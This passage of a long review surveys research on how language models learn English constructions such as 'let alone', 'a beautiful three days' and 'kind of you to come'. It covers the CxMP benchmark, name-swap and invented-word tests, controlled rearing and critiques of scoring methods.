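Only three of the 36 models averaged above 90% on meaning: the smaller Ettin encoder, the Ettin decoder and Pythia-12b. Olmo2-13b did far worse than Pythia-12b, although it is slightly bigger and was trained on nearly twenty times as much text, and Scivetti and colleagues don't explain why. The threshold is also rough for smaller models, since an Ettin encoder with 150 million parameters scored 78.0%.

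They also report that every model trained on a child's amount of text fails the new meaning test, but their full table of results includes no such model. Of the 36 models in the table, BERT had the least training text, at three billion tokens. The failure is plausible, but it can't be attributed to the amount of text alone. OPT-125M, which has nearly the same design as the model in *Unpacking Let Alone*, was trained on 1,800 times as much text and still scored at chance, so a model that small may fail whatever text it is trained on.

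Scivetti and colleagues found knowledge of the meaning in much smaller models than earlier work had, and they credit their better test items. The new items probably do help. But the researchers also tested many medium-sized models that nobody had tested on the old crate items, and they don't report scores for the 36 models on those items. Pythia-12b might have done quite well on them too. The closest evidence is in *CxMP*, whose "let alone" items rank people by arbitrary names, and only larger models improve on those items (see "Role swaps and invented words across nine constructions").

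### When the construction contradicts the world

A model could score high on the rock examples without having learned which of the two rocks "let alone" ranks higher. The phrase might only signal that difficulty is relevant, causing the model to rely more on the information it already has about rocks. The model would then prefer the true follow-up more strongly after "let alone" than after "or", and so pass the test.

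Scivetti and colleagues therefore reversed the items, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one." The construction implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model passes if "let alone" moves it closer to that odd conclusion than "or" does, even if it still favours the truth. For example, an item counts as correct if the model favours the truth about rocks by 3 bits after "or" but by only 1 bit after "let alone".

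A model that only relies more heavily on its world knowledge would fail these reversed items. A model can also make the opposite mistake. The smallest Ettin encoder scored 32.0% on the ordinary items, far enough below chance to mean that "let alone" usually weakened its preference for the true follow-up. If the phrase has this effect only because it is unfamiliar, a model could do well on the reversed items without understanding it. Both sets are therefore needed to show that a model has learned the direction of the ranking.

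The study reports scores on both sets for the three best models. Pythia-12b improved similarly on the two sets during training and ended somewhat higher on the ordinary items. The two Ettin models depended much more on plausibility. Early in training, their scores jumped on the ordinary items but not on the reversed ones, where they didn't stay above chance until much later.

This affects the claim about size, because the 93.3% score for a model with 400 million parameters comes only from the ordinary items. Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the Ettin models may grasp the construction mainly where world knowledge supports it, which would be the partial grasp of meaning illustrated by the Berlin and Warsaw example. The evidence that a model can follow "let alone" when it contradicts common sense comes from a model with 12 billion parameters.

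Even Pythia-12b may have learned less than the full meaning Fillmore and colleagues describe. It could pass both sets by learning only the rule that whatever follows "let alone" is the harder thing, without grasping why failing at the easier thing means failing at the harder one. That rule is still a large part of the meaning, though, and it is much more than a fact about rocks.

### Form before meaning

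Scivetti and colleagues tested 19 publicly released copies of Pythia-12b saved at different points in its training, with more closely spaced copies from the early stages. Scores on form peaked early, but scores on meaning rose above chance only well after the model had levelled off on BLiMP, a standard test of grammar, and COMPS, which tests knowledge about kinds of things.

The gap also exists in the finished models. OPT-125M scored 98.4% on form and 50.9% on meaning. The smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, was almost as good on form as the largest. Scivetti and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that a model trained only on text learns form and meaning together, as people do according to the usage-based view.

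Part of the gap probably comes from the tests. The form tests are close to those that models in the 2025 experiment passed without having seen "let alone" in use, so a model that scores high early in training may not have learned the form of this construction. It may know only that "and" is more flexible. One test is also doubtful for "not to mention". It treats "I could lift a tiny rock, not to mention a huge one" as ungrammatical, but "not to mention" is quite normal in positive sentences, such as Fillmore and colleagues' example "She beat Smith at chess, not to mention Jones".

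Pythia also had far more exposure to "let alone" than a child does. The phrase occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, or roughly 750,000 times in total, compared with fewer than 400 times in the text for the child-scale models. A child who hears the phrase a few hundred times grows up able to use it, so Pythia-12b is poor evidence about how people learn it, even if it learns the same meaning.

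### What grows together with the meaning

If "let alone" ranks things on a scale, learning about sizes and weights might help a model learn it. To look for signs of this, Scivetti and colleagues used EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge divided into domains. For each saved copy of Pythia-12b, they calculated how much it had improved since the previous one on "let alone" and its relatives, and on the other tests. Comparing improvements is better than comparing scores because almost all scores rise during training, so any two would look related.

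Models' improvement on the meaning of the four constructions correlated at 0.48 with their improvement on EWoK's physical relations, but hardly at all with improvement on the constructions' form or on BLiMP. This fits the idea that learning the meaning of "let alone" depends on knowledge about the world, while learning its form is part of learning grammar.

The evidence is weak, however. Nineteen copies give only 18 improvements to correlate, and a rough 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about 0 to nearly 0.8. Physical relations also had the strongest correlation of several domains, and the strongest of several correlations tends to be an overestimate. More than half of the templates concern good and bad things, such as meals, which seem to have little to do with physical relations.

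A larger sample also wouldn't show the direction of influence. Knowledge about rocks might help a model learn "let alone", sentences with "let alone" might teach it about rocks, or learning both might depend on some more general ability that develops late. Scivetti and colleagues say that their evidence isn't causal and that nobody knows what would happen if the relevant knowledge were missing from the training text. Controlled rearing could answer that by training a model without sentences that compare sizes and weights, then testing whether it still learns which rock ranks higher in a "let alone" sentence.

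## Role swaps and invented words across nine constructions

The experiments described so far each cover one or a few constructions and differ in their models and scoring, so readers cannot use them to tell whether a given model handles the ditransitive better than the resultative. *CxMP*, a benchmark that Miyu Oba and Saku Sugawara released in February 2026, tests nine constructions in one format. It contains about 43,000 pairs, each with a sentence that uses the construction and a statement about what the sentence implies. Every statement has a plausible and an implausible version, and a model passes if it gives the plausible one the higher probability.

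The table shows an example of each construction. The last column is the share of checked items on which at least two of three native speakers chose the plausible version.

| Construction | Example | What the statements are about | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let alone" | He can't help Gianna, let alone Nancy | who is harder or easier to help | 97% |
| Causative "with" | Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | who provided it, who received it | 97% |
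| "Way" | She pushed her way into the room | moving or staying, with or without effort | 98% |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. Gianna works harder than Nancy | who becomes stronger | 100% |
| Conative | Gianna kicked at the ball | whether it is clear that she succeeded | 68% |
| Ditransitive | Gianna bought Nancy a gift | who gave it, who received it | 100% |
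| Caused motion | Gianna pulled Nancy out of the water | who moved the other, who got moved | 97% |
| Resultative | Gianna pushed Nancy awake | who caused the change, who woke up | 99% |
| Intransitive motion | Gianna ran into Nancy | who moved, and toward whom | 99% |

The human check covered 896 items and 168 people. The majority of an item's three readers was right on 96.65% of the items, and all three agreed on 83.59%. These figures imply that a single reader was right between 91% and 93% of the time. That is a fairer standard for a model than the majority's accuracy, since a model answers alone.

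The conative items are the weakest part of the test. The expected answer is that "kicked at the ball" leaves it unclear whether she managed to kick it, but a reader could reasonably assume that she did. A model's low score on these items may be due more to the labels than to a failure to understand the construction.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the example sentences by filling in templates. Oba and Sugawara then asked GPT-5 whether each statement fitted its sentence, and scored only the pairs it confirmed. This check was likely to remove items that GPT-5 would misjudge before GPT-5 itself was tested.

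### Four questions about a receipt

In most items, the two versions of a statement differ only in a name, so the model chooses between "Gianna" and "Nancy". It could choose correctly out of habit. To detect this, Oba and Sugawara ask about both roles and swap the names in the first sentence. This gives four items for the receipt example, and the table shows how four fixed habits perform on them.

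| Item and right answer | Picks the first name | Picks the nearest name | Always picks Gianna | Gianna provides, Nancy receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. Who provided it? (Gianna) | right | wrong | right | right |
| Same sentence. Who received it? (Nancy) | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. Who provided it? (Nancy) | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
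| Same sentence. Who received it? (Gianna) | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Each habit gets two of the four right, which is the chance score. The swap doesn't detect a model that always picks the first name, because the provider comes first in both sentences, but asking about the receiver does. The swap is needed to detect the habit in the last column, which seems odd with Gianna and Nancy but is natural with a teacher and a student. A model that expects teachers to teach will get "The teacher taught the student English" right without attending to who is the subject, but will get "The student taught the teacher English" wrong.

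Oba and Sugawara measure bias in two ways. The first is the gap between a model's average scores on the original and swapped sentences, and the second is the gap between its average scores on the two kinds of statement. A model that always picks the first name has no gap on the first measure and a gap of 100 points on the second.

Neither measure reliably detects a model that prefers one name to another. The names come at random from lists of popular baby names, so the preferred name will be the right answer about as often in the original sentences as in the swapped ones, and the averages will match. Giving credit only when a model gets all four items right would catch this habit. Every habit in the table would then score zero, and random guessing would score one in sixteen.

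The swaps also guard against a bias in the scoring. Oba and Sugawara divide the log-probability of the whole text by its number of tokens, which can favor a name that the model splits into two tokens. Suppose the text before the name takes 15 tokens and 60 bits. A one-token name that adds 3 bits gives an average of 63/16, or 3.94 bits per token. A two-token name that adds 4.5 bits is less probable, but its average is 64.5/17, or 3.79, so it scores better. With the swap, the two-token name is the wrong answer as often as the right one.

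### What a perfect score would leave open

A model could pass all four receipt items without knowing anything about the causative "with" construction. It needs only the general rule that in an active English sentence the first person named does something to the second. The same rule is enough for the ditransitive, caused motion, the resultative and intransitive motion.

The statements already contain the meaning that the construction adds. "The one who gave the gift is Gianna" presupposes that somebody gave a gift, so the model doesn't have to infer a transfer from "Gianna bought Nancy a gift". It could give the same answer for "Gianna bought a gift for Nancy", which lacks the construction.

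*Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for the Caused-Motion Construction* (Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze, 2025) tests whether models understand the motion that the construction adds to a sentence. It collects real examples and tests models from six families, including OpenAI's, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Most of the models struggled, though a model could fail this test and still identify who did the pulling.

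The comparative correlative items have a different weakness. In the examples Oba and Sugawara print, the right answer is always the person named first, as in "Gianna works harder than Nancy". Swapping the names or reversing the two halves of the correlative doesn't change that, so a model that always picks the first name would get every item right. Adding "Nancy works less hard than Gianna" would fix this, because Gianna would still be the right answer but would come second.

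The "way" construction has no participants to swap. The right answers in the printed example are "moving" and "with effort", and a model might prefer those regardless of the first sentence. That could be why scores on this construction rose and fell across model sizes with no trend.

The conative items have the best design, despite their doubtful labels. Half of them use a plain transitive such as "kicked the ball", which changes the right answer from "unclear" to "clear". To do well on both halves, a model's answers have to depend on "at".

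### Which models pass

Models trained on about as much text as a child encounters scored near chance (0.5), and slightly larger models did little better. RoBERTa-large scored 0.674, RoBERTa-base 0.573, Pythia-410m 0.544 and GPT-2 medium 0.537. Both RoBERTa models outscored Pythia, although Pythia had five times as much training text. Oba and Sugawara suggest that RoBERTa benefits from learning to predict missing words from the words on both sides.

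Within the Pythia family, scores on most constructions began to rise at about 1.4 billion parameters. Scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved only in the larger models, which agrees with Pythia's "let alone" scores in the previous section.

More training text seemed to help too, as performance on every construction improved between 300 billion and one trillion tokens. But the models compared also differed in size and in the source of their text, so the amount of text may not fully explain the improvement.

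GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions accurately. Oba and Sugawara couldn't access its probabilities, so they showed it two texts in random order and asked which was more likely. They treat its score as an approximate upper bound for open models, but GPT-5 had written the sentences, so the bound is generous. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, still failed on some constructions. The abstract of the July 2026 version of *CxMP* states the conclusion more cautiously than the February one, saying that understanding remains limited "for some constructions".

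### Instruction tuning

A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers, which helps turn it into a chat assistant. Oba and Sugawara compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The tuned versions generally scored higher, with consistent gains on argument-structure constructions such as the ditransitive and the resultative, but they scored lower on "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

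One possible explanation is that questions about who did what to whom are common in the tuning examples, so a tuned model gets better at using knowledge it already had. Few requests depend on what "let alone" implies. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment covers only one family of models.

The drop on the comparative correlative is especially hard to interpret because the first-named person is always the correct answer, so a model could lose points merely by becoming less inclined to pick the first name. For "let alone", it would help to know whether the tuned models lost points equally on the "harder" and "easier" statements, because a model that repeats the names in their original order gets "Helping Gianna is easier than helping Nancy" right and the "more difficult" version wrong.

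### Guessing, then habits, then better answers

The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, released copies saved during training. Oba and Sugawara tested these copies for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, the models reached roughly 80% after about 50 billion tokens and then gained only a point or two. Scores on *CxMP* rose slowly from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training, at around five trillion tokens for the larger model.

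The bias measures started low, rose and then fell. Oba and Sugawara infer that the models first guessed, then relied on shallow heuristics, and finally answered more accurately. The gap between original and swapped sentences was clearest for common nouns such as "teacher", where the roles have a usual order. The gap between the two kinds of statement was clearest for artificial labels such as "Name B", perhaps because unfamiliar strings lead a model to rely on position.

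Part of the final fall in the gap occurs because a higher average score limits how large the gap can be. If a model's average over the two kinds of statement is m, the gap between them can be at most 2 × min(m, 1 − m). At an average of 50% the gap can be as large as 100 points, but at 90% it can't exceed 20. The rise in the gap is more informative, because a model that guesses and a model that always picks the first name have the same average score, and only the gap distinguishes them.

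### Replacing the words

A model can also get the right answer from the verb. If its training text often describes people pulling others out of water, it doesn't need the caused-motion construction to work out who moved whom. Invented words remove this cue.

People can get some meaning from a sentence pattern alone. In a 2006 experiment, Edward Kako gave people sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax" and found that the properties they attributed to the event matched what linguists say the constructions mean. In *Evidence for automatic accessing of constructional meaning* (2013), Johnson and Goldberg found that such sentences prime verbs with a matching meaning. For example, "He lorped it on the molp" primes "put" more than "decorated".

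Models can benefit from learning this too. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited*, trained small models on speech addressed to children and found that scrambling word order damaged the models' representations of verbs more than replacing the neighboring content words did.

For their invented-word test, Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in the ditransitive, resultative, caused-motion and intransitive-motion items with pronounceable nonsense, but kept words like "the" and endings like "-ed". Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply on all four constructions but stayed slightly above chance. They fell less on the two motion constructions, which contain a preposition. Kako had found that such small words made little difference to people.

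The drop in scores is surprising because the general rule about the first person named doesn't require any vocabulary. If Llama had relied on that rule, its scores should have stayed about the same. It seems to have relied on the verbs instead, or else the invented words disrupted whatever it normally does.

Oba and Sugawara describe the model as declining "unlike humans", but they didn't test people on their invented-word items, and Kako's participants did a different task. Their description of the method also doesn't make clear whether they replaced the verbs in the statements, such as "gave" and "received", with nonsense too. If they did, even a perfect reader would have had trouble with some items.

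### Are invented words a fair test?

Oba and Sugawara concede that invented words may make test items unnatural, so that a model does worse than it should. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) avoids this problem by filling the patterns with random real words, as in "She traded her the epicenter". The experimenters then measured whether the model's vector for "traded" was closer to that of a verb typical of the construction than to those of three other verbs. But real words have meanings of their own. Trading something already involves handing it over, so in this example a vector close to "gave" could come from the verb rather than the construction.

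Invented words don't put people and models on equal terms either. People get hints from spelling, since many English words beginning with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", have to do with light. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models show little sensitivity to such hints. The software that Oba and Sugawara used builds each nonsense word from the original, so the two may share letters, and a person might notice the resemblance when a model doesn't. So if people do better than models on such items, part of the difference could come from the words rather than the construction.

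### Whole passages of nonsense

Newer models can interpret nonsense text much longer than one sentence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced the content words of ordinary passages with random pronounceable strings and asked models to translate them into English. One passage explained that US federal law overrides state law, using labels on medical devices as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, recovered the legal principle almost completely but changed the medical devices to cigarettes.

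The meaning of the invented words here comes mostly from context. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own. Given the sentence within a longer passage, also full of nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, measured this on 150 passages with GPT-5.1. They scored each translation by its similarity to the original, where 1 is identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. The best score, 0.99, was for an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. But the model also scored 0.92 on an unpublished student essay, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

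They also removed further cues to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the passages | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard nonsense words | 0.589 |
| Most punctuation removed | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Capital letters and numerals removed | 0.476 |

Removing prepositions hurt performance, as one would expect if constructions matter, since a preposition often marks which construction a sentence contains. But removing capitals and numerals hurt slightly more, since capitals show which strings are names and numerals can reveal the topic. In a sports report about a player with "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", Gemini recognised American football and filled in "receptions" and "yards". Once a model has identified the topic, it can guess many of the other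 words from what it knows about football.

These results weaken the case that invented words alone make language models fail, and Llama 3.1 70B's score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The results are much less informative about constructions, because a translation can be close to the original even if the model has mixed up who gave what to whom in one sentence. Lupyan and Yang also acknowledge that mid-range scores on their measure can't distinguish a translation with the right gist from one with a few right details.

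They also found that only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, succeed at the task. Ordinary instruction-tuned models do it badly, and base models can't do it at all. So the ability may not show up in probabilities, which Oba and Sugawara used to test Llama. Hu and Levy based their case for measuring probabilities instead of prompting on models that didn't reason at length.

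The obvious next experiment is to give a reasoning model role swaps with invented words, such as "Gianna norped Nancy the blick" and "Nancy norped Gianna the blick", and ask who ended up with the blick. Nobody appears to have published this. The nearest result is from June 2026, when Bonial and colleagues tested coercion with invented words whose meaning the model could work out from earlier context. Like people, the models more readily let a container stand for its contents, as in "drink the bottle", than the reverse. Larger models did better, but because the context supplied the word's meaning, the construction contributed less than it does in Kako's sentences.

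## Which words fit "a beautiful three days"

Invented words remove the influence of vocabulary from a test, but a test can also rely on vocabulary when a construction accepts some real words and rejects others. "They spent a beautiful three days in London" is fine, but hardly anyone would say "She bought a blue three pencils". A model that knew only the order of the word classes would accept both.

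Linguists call this pattern AANN, for article, adjective, numeral and noun. It breaks several ordinary rules of English. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, but "days" is plural. Numbers normally come before adjectives, as in "three beautiful days". The adjective, which is optional almost everywhere else, is required here, since "a three days" is ungrammatical.

The linguist Stephanie Solt argued in 2007 that the phrase has to function as a single unit, the way three days in London make up one stay. Units of time and distance fit the pattern best. Other nouns can fit if the situation groups what they name into a unit, so "a hungry thirty hikers" sounds better when the hikers are one party. The adjective also has to suit a unit. "Mere" and "whopping" fit easily because they describe the amount. "Beautiful" can describe the three days as a whole, but "blue" can only describe each pencil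 in a group. Linguists call adjectives like "blue" stubbornly distributive. "Large" is another, because "The chairs are large" can't mean that there are a lot of chairs.

### GPT-3's ratings

Mahowald (2023), in *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*, tested whether GPT-3 respects these limits. He used a 2022 version, so the results are out of date, but later experiments rely on his sentences.

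His prompt had the same format as the grammar test of Zhou and colleagues, with sentences marked "good" or "bad" before the new one. He turned the model's probabilities for those two words into a rating. On a standard collection of linguists' examples, this method matched the published labels 84% of the time, close to the 86% agreement among people. GPT-3 then rated 12,960 sentences built from templates. For comparison, 190 people rated 18 sentences each, giving one rating for each of 3,420 sentences.

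The table gives average ratings for five combinations, worked out from Mahowald's regression coefficients. Both scales have a maximum of 1.

| Combination | Example | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount adjective, time noun | a mere five days | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Quality adjective, time noun | a beautiful five days | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Amount adjective, object noun | a mere five pencils | 0.93 | 0.80 |
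| Quality adjective, object noun | a lovely five pencils | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Stubbornly distributive adjective, object noun | a blue five pencils | 0.03 | 0.35 |

GPT-3 and people both rated the blue pencils worst. But GPT-3 rated "a lovely five pencils" about as high as "a beautiful five days", while people rated it lower. GPT-3 was weaker at applying the limit on nouns, which matters most here because it follows most directly from the idea of a unit. Its ratings still varied by noun, with distances above times and times above works of art.

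People and GPT-3 also differed on broken versions of the construction. People found four of these about equally bad. GPT-3 gave low scores to "a five days" (0.12) and "a beautiful five day" (0.27), but high scores to "a five beautiful days" (0.77) and "beautiful five days" without the article (0.79).

Some linguists had claimed that "a beautiful mere five days" is better than "a mere beautiful five days". GPT-3 rated the opposite order slightly higher, and the people Mahowald asked had no clear preference, so the claim may be wrong.

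GPT-3 also preferred a singular verb after times and distances ("A beautiful five days is ...") and a plural verb after people and works of art. This matches published judgments, although Mahowald collected no human ratings for this part. He concludes that GPT-3 had learned the form of the construction fairly well, but that this doesn't show it understood the meaning.

### Whether the noun counts as a measure

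Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, looked for the meaning in BERT's vectors. They started with properties that people had listed for more than 4,000 English words. For example, the response "found in kitchens" became the features "found" and "kitchen". They then fitted a regression that predicts a word's features from its BERT vectors, and applied it to single occurrences of a word in a sentence.

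This allowed them to compare "days" in "The family spent a lovely three days in London" with "days" in "The family spent three lovely days in London". Across 1,000 of Mahowald's sentences, the construction raised the features "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow" most, and lowered "animal", "leg", "child", "human" and "please" most. The effect extends to nouns that aren't normally units. In "They consumed an ugly five meals", the "measure" score for "meals" was 0.18, compared with 0.05 in "They consumed five ugly meals".

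"Measure", "one" and "unit" are what Solt's account would predict. "Green" and "grow" make no sense, which shows some of the method's noise. Chronis and colleagues also say they can't be certain which effects come from BERT and which from the regression.

A bigger problem is that BERT could produce the same result by learning which nouns usually appear in the construction, without learning that the phrase presents its contents as one thing. BERT learned by filling in missing words, and Mahowald found that the great majority of real examples contain measurement nouns. The vector for any noun in that position may therefore shift towards "days" and "miles", the words BERT predicts there.

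### Training a model that has never seen the construction

GPT-3's ratings don't show where its knowledge came from, since it was trained on far more text than anyone could search by hand. It might have been repeating phrases from that text. Researchers can find out with controlled rearing, the method from the "let alone" experiment, by comparing a model trained without the chosen evidence with one trained on everything. The name alludes to experiments in which scientists raise animals without a particular experience. Training new models for every question is expensive, so most researchers use small ones. They use the method to study many kinds of grammar, including how a learner finds out that a construction excludes a verb (see "Verbs and adjectives that a construction excludes").

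Misra and Mahowald (2024) applied it to AANN in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They trained models with 97 million parameters on 100 million words, as in the "let alone" experiment. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and reported the averages.

The researchers first had to find every instance of the construction. Their first search pattern caught only 29 of 49 examples in a sample they had checked by hand, and the third and final version caught 17 of 18. That version found 2,448 instances, about 0.02% of the sentences. The researchers replaced these with other text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

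To test the models, they took 2,027 of Mahowald's sentences that people had rated above 7 out of 10 and that didn't occur in the training text. They compared each with four corrupted versions, shown here with an example of their own:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | a whopping ninety LMs |
| Order swapped | a ninety whopping LMs |
| No article | whopping ninety LMs |
| No adjective | a ninety LMs |
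| No numeral | a whopping LMs |

The score for a phrase C is

score(C) = (1 / |C|) · log [ p(C | prefix) / u(C) ]

where p is the model's probability for the phrase after the words that precede it, u is the probability based only on how common each word is, and |C| is the phrase's length in tokens. Dividing by u stops a phrase from winning just because its words are frequent. An item counts as correct only if the proper version beats all four others.

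Misra and Mahowald calculate chance performance as 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so they aren't independent. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first one time in five, so 20% is a fairer baseline.

Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, compared with 83% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Models trained without any examples of the construction scored 47%, well above either baseline. Simple models that predict a word from the one or three words before it scored 0%, so short word sequences alone can't explain the result.

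The search may have missed some instances, and a few might be enough to teach the pattern. To check, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the instances with an ungrammatical order, such as "ninety whopping a LMs", and left the others in place. If 300 stray examples could teach a construction, the models should have learned the ungrammatical one, but their scores hardly changed. When Misra and Mahowald replaced all the instances with that order, the models got only 37% on it, but still got about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen.

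They also tested the limits on vocabulary. The small models' scores followed human ratings across classes of adjectives and nouns, including the low ratings for stubbornly distributive adjectives, whether or not the models had seen the construction. That is impressive, but it casts doubt on the idea that a model learns the constraint as part of the construction, since a model can't learn a fact about AANN from examples it never had. It may instead have learned that "mere" often appears next to a number and "blue" seldom does, in any construction. Or it may have learned that "blue" applies to things one at a time, which would be knowledge of the adjective's meaning, not the construction's.

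### Which sentences supplied the evidence

Misra and Mahowald then removed more common patterns that might have taught the models about AANN. The table shows the effect in models that were also trained without AANN itself.

| Pattern removed | Example | Instances | Effect on AANN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other determiners with the same word order | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
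| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural noun | a few plums | 55,373 | large drop |
| All measure phrases treated as singular, including "a few plums" | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | large drop |
| "A" before an adjective, until it was as rare as "a" before a numeral | a tall tree | 571,874 | large drop |
| Random sentences, as a control | | 571,874 | smaller drop |

Surprisingly, "the usual forty dollars" hardly matters, although it has the same order as AANN and differs only in the article. The models evidently learned the word order easily but needed other examples of "a" before a plural, such as "a few plums". Without the measure phrases, unseen AANN phrases became 36.5% less likely on average, even though the random control removed about nine times as many instances.

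Sentences like "Six months is a long time" are the most interesting evidence, because they treat a plural as one quantity, as AANN does. Removing them from the training data might deprive a model of that idea, but it also removes examples of plural nouns appearing with singular words, and the experiment can't distinguish the two effects. The drop from removing "a" before adjectives is partly a surface effect, since it also appeared in a simple model that looks back only three words.

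This experiment also uses a weaker measure than the first, because it reports only the score of the correct phrase and does not compare it with the corrupted versions. A drop therefore shows that AANN became less expected, but the model may still have scored it higher than "a ninety whopping LMs".

When the models did see AANN during training, removing the related patterns mattered much less, but the variety of the AANN examples mattered. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 instances in half, one half with many different words in the open slots and the other with few, and trained models on each. Varied adjectives or nouns led to higher scores for new phrases, while varied numerals made little difference. Usage-based linguists would expect variety to help, since hearing many different words in a slot suggests that it can take new ones.

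Part of the effect may come from the words "great" and "additional", which account for 466 of the 1,224 instances in the half with few adjectives. "A great many things" is close to a fixed phrase, so a learner could reasonably store it whole and infer nothing from it about "a beautiful three days".

### Finding evidence nobody thought of

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources of evidence they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the relevant sentences using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given training sentence were given slightly more weight in training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement and reflexives, they set aside the sentences that contain the phenomenon, then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For all 15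 phenomena, accuracy fell further than after removing similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 points. The influential sentences were about 4.7 times as likely as random ones to share some of the phenomenon's structure.

AANN was not among the 15, but the result makes it more plausible that models commonly learn rare patterns from related ones. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues that put invented words into the training text. The models learned to use a word in sentences like those they had seen it in, but not in a related structure. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested influence functions on up to 5.6 billion tokens and found that the top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the property in question.

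### "It was kind of you to come"

A second construction limits its adjectives more strictly. Speakers use sentences like "It was kind of you to come" to judge a person by something they did. *The nice-of-you construction and its fragments* (Goldberg and Herbst, 2021) reports 782 examples in a corpus of American English, with 166 different adjectives. "Nice" accounts for 18% of the examples, while 97 of the adjectives occur only once, so speakers use the pattern with new words.

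The adjective has to reflect on the person, so a list of positive and negative adjectives would not capture the limit. "Lucky" is positive, but "It was lucky of him to win" is odd because luck depends on circumstances. "Big", "cold" and "rich" usually describe size, temperature and wealth, but they can fit through coercion, in which a word takes on a sense that suits the construction around it. "It was big of him to apologise" means that he was generous, "cold of him" means unfeeling, and "rich of you" means that you are in no position to criticise. The adjective must also describe someone with intentions, so "It was good of the dishwasher to turn itself off" works only as a joke that gives the dishwasher intentions.

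In 2025, the journal *Language and Cognition* published a study that used surprisal from GPT-2 to test which words fit this construction, but it retracted the study in April 2026. The retraction notice, Language and Cognition's *Surprisal and constructional compatibility* (2026), lists 15 non-existent references, one of which gives Goldberg and Herbst's real paper a false title and the wrong journal. The editor no longer had confidence in the results, and the author agreed to the retraction. The study's figures can't count as evidence about what GPT-2 has learned.

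Surprisal would be a doubtful test here anyway. GPT-2 could assign "of you" lower surprisal after "It was kind" than after "It was tall" just because "kind of you" was common in its training data. The difference would be weak evidence that the model has learned that "kind" is a judgment of the person.

### Telling meaning from word classes

So a model that handles these constructions may have learned what they mean, or only which classes of words occur together. A model can handle a lot using word classes alone. "Day after day" and "face to face" belong to a construction with no fixed words, and Rozner and colleagues point out that a learner can acquire it from text only by generalising over nouns and prepositions. Their later work found that child-scale models make this generalisation to varying degrees, with better scores for phrases that people find more acceptable.

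The same kind of learning could explain nearly everything reported about AANN, including the "measure" scores in BERT and the low scores for blue pencils. It also needs fewer assumptions, so it is the more likely explanation for the small models. But the two explanations overlap, because "days", "miles" and "pages" form a class based on their meaning, and a model that groups them together already has some of the relevant semantics. Nobody has shown, though, that the model treats the whole phrase as describing one thing.

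Solt's examples suggest how to test this. "The essay consisted of a few eloquent paragraphs separated by pages of gibberish" is fine, but "The essay consisted of an eloquent few paragraphs separated by pages of gibberish" is odd, because "an eloquent few paragraphs" has to refer to one unbroken stretch. The two sentences use nearly the same words, and the AANN phrase in the odd one is fine on its own. Chronis and colleagues cite this contrast to explain the construction, but they didn't test BERT on it.

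The test would measure the surprisal of "separated" after each version, and do the same for "followed", which fits both. Suppose that "separated" has a surprisal of 9 bits after "a few eloquent paragraphs" and 12 after "an eloquent few paragraphs", while "followed" has 8 and 8.5. The construction then adds 3 bits to "separated" but only 0.5 to "followed", so the other 2.5 bits come from the clash. A model that had learned only word classes should show an average difference near zero over many such items.

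The test needs one more control. "Separated" requires more than one paragraph, so a model might give it a low probability merely because the phrase starts with "an". A continuation such as "arranged in order of length" also requires several paragraphs but lets them stay together, so it should cause no extra surprisal.

For "kind of you", adjectives that change their meaning in the construction make a better test than adjectives that don't fit it. Changing "of" to "for" in "It was cold of him to walk home" removes the implication that he was unkind and adds one about the weather. Asking a model which implication each version has, with "big" and "rich" in other items, would show whether the construction changes how it interprets the adjective. The model couldn't get the answer from how often "cold" appears before "of him".

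## Verbs and adjectives that a construction excludes

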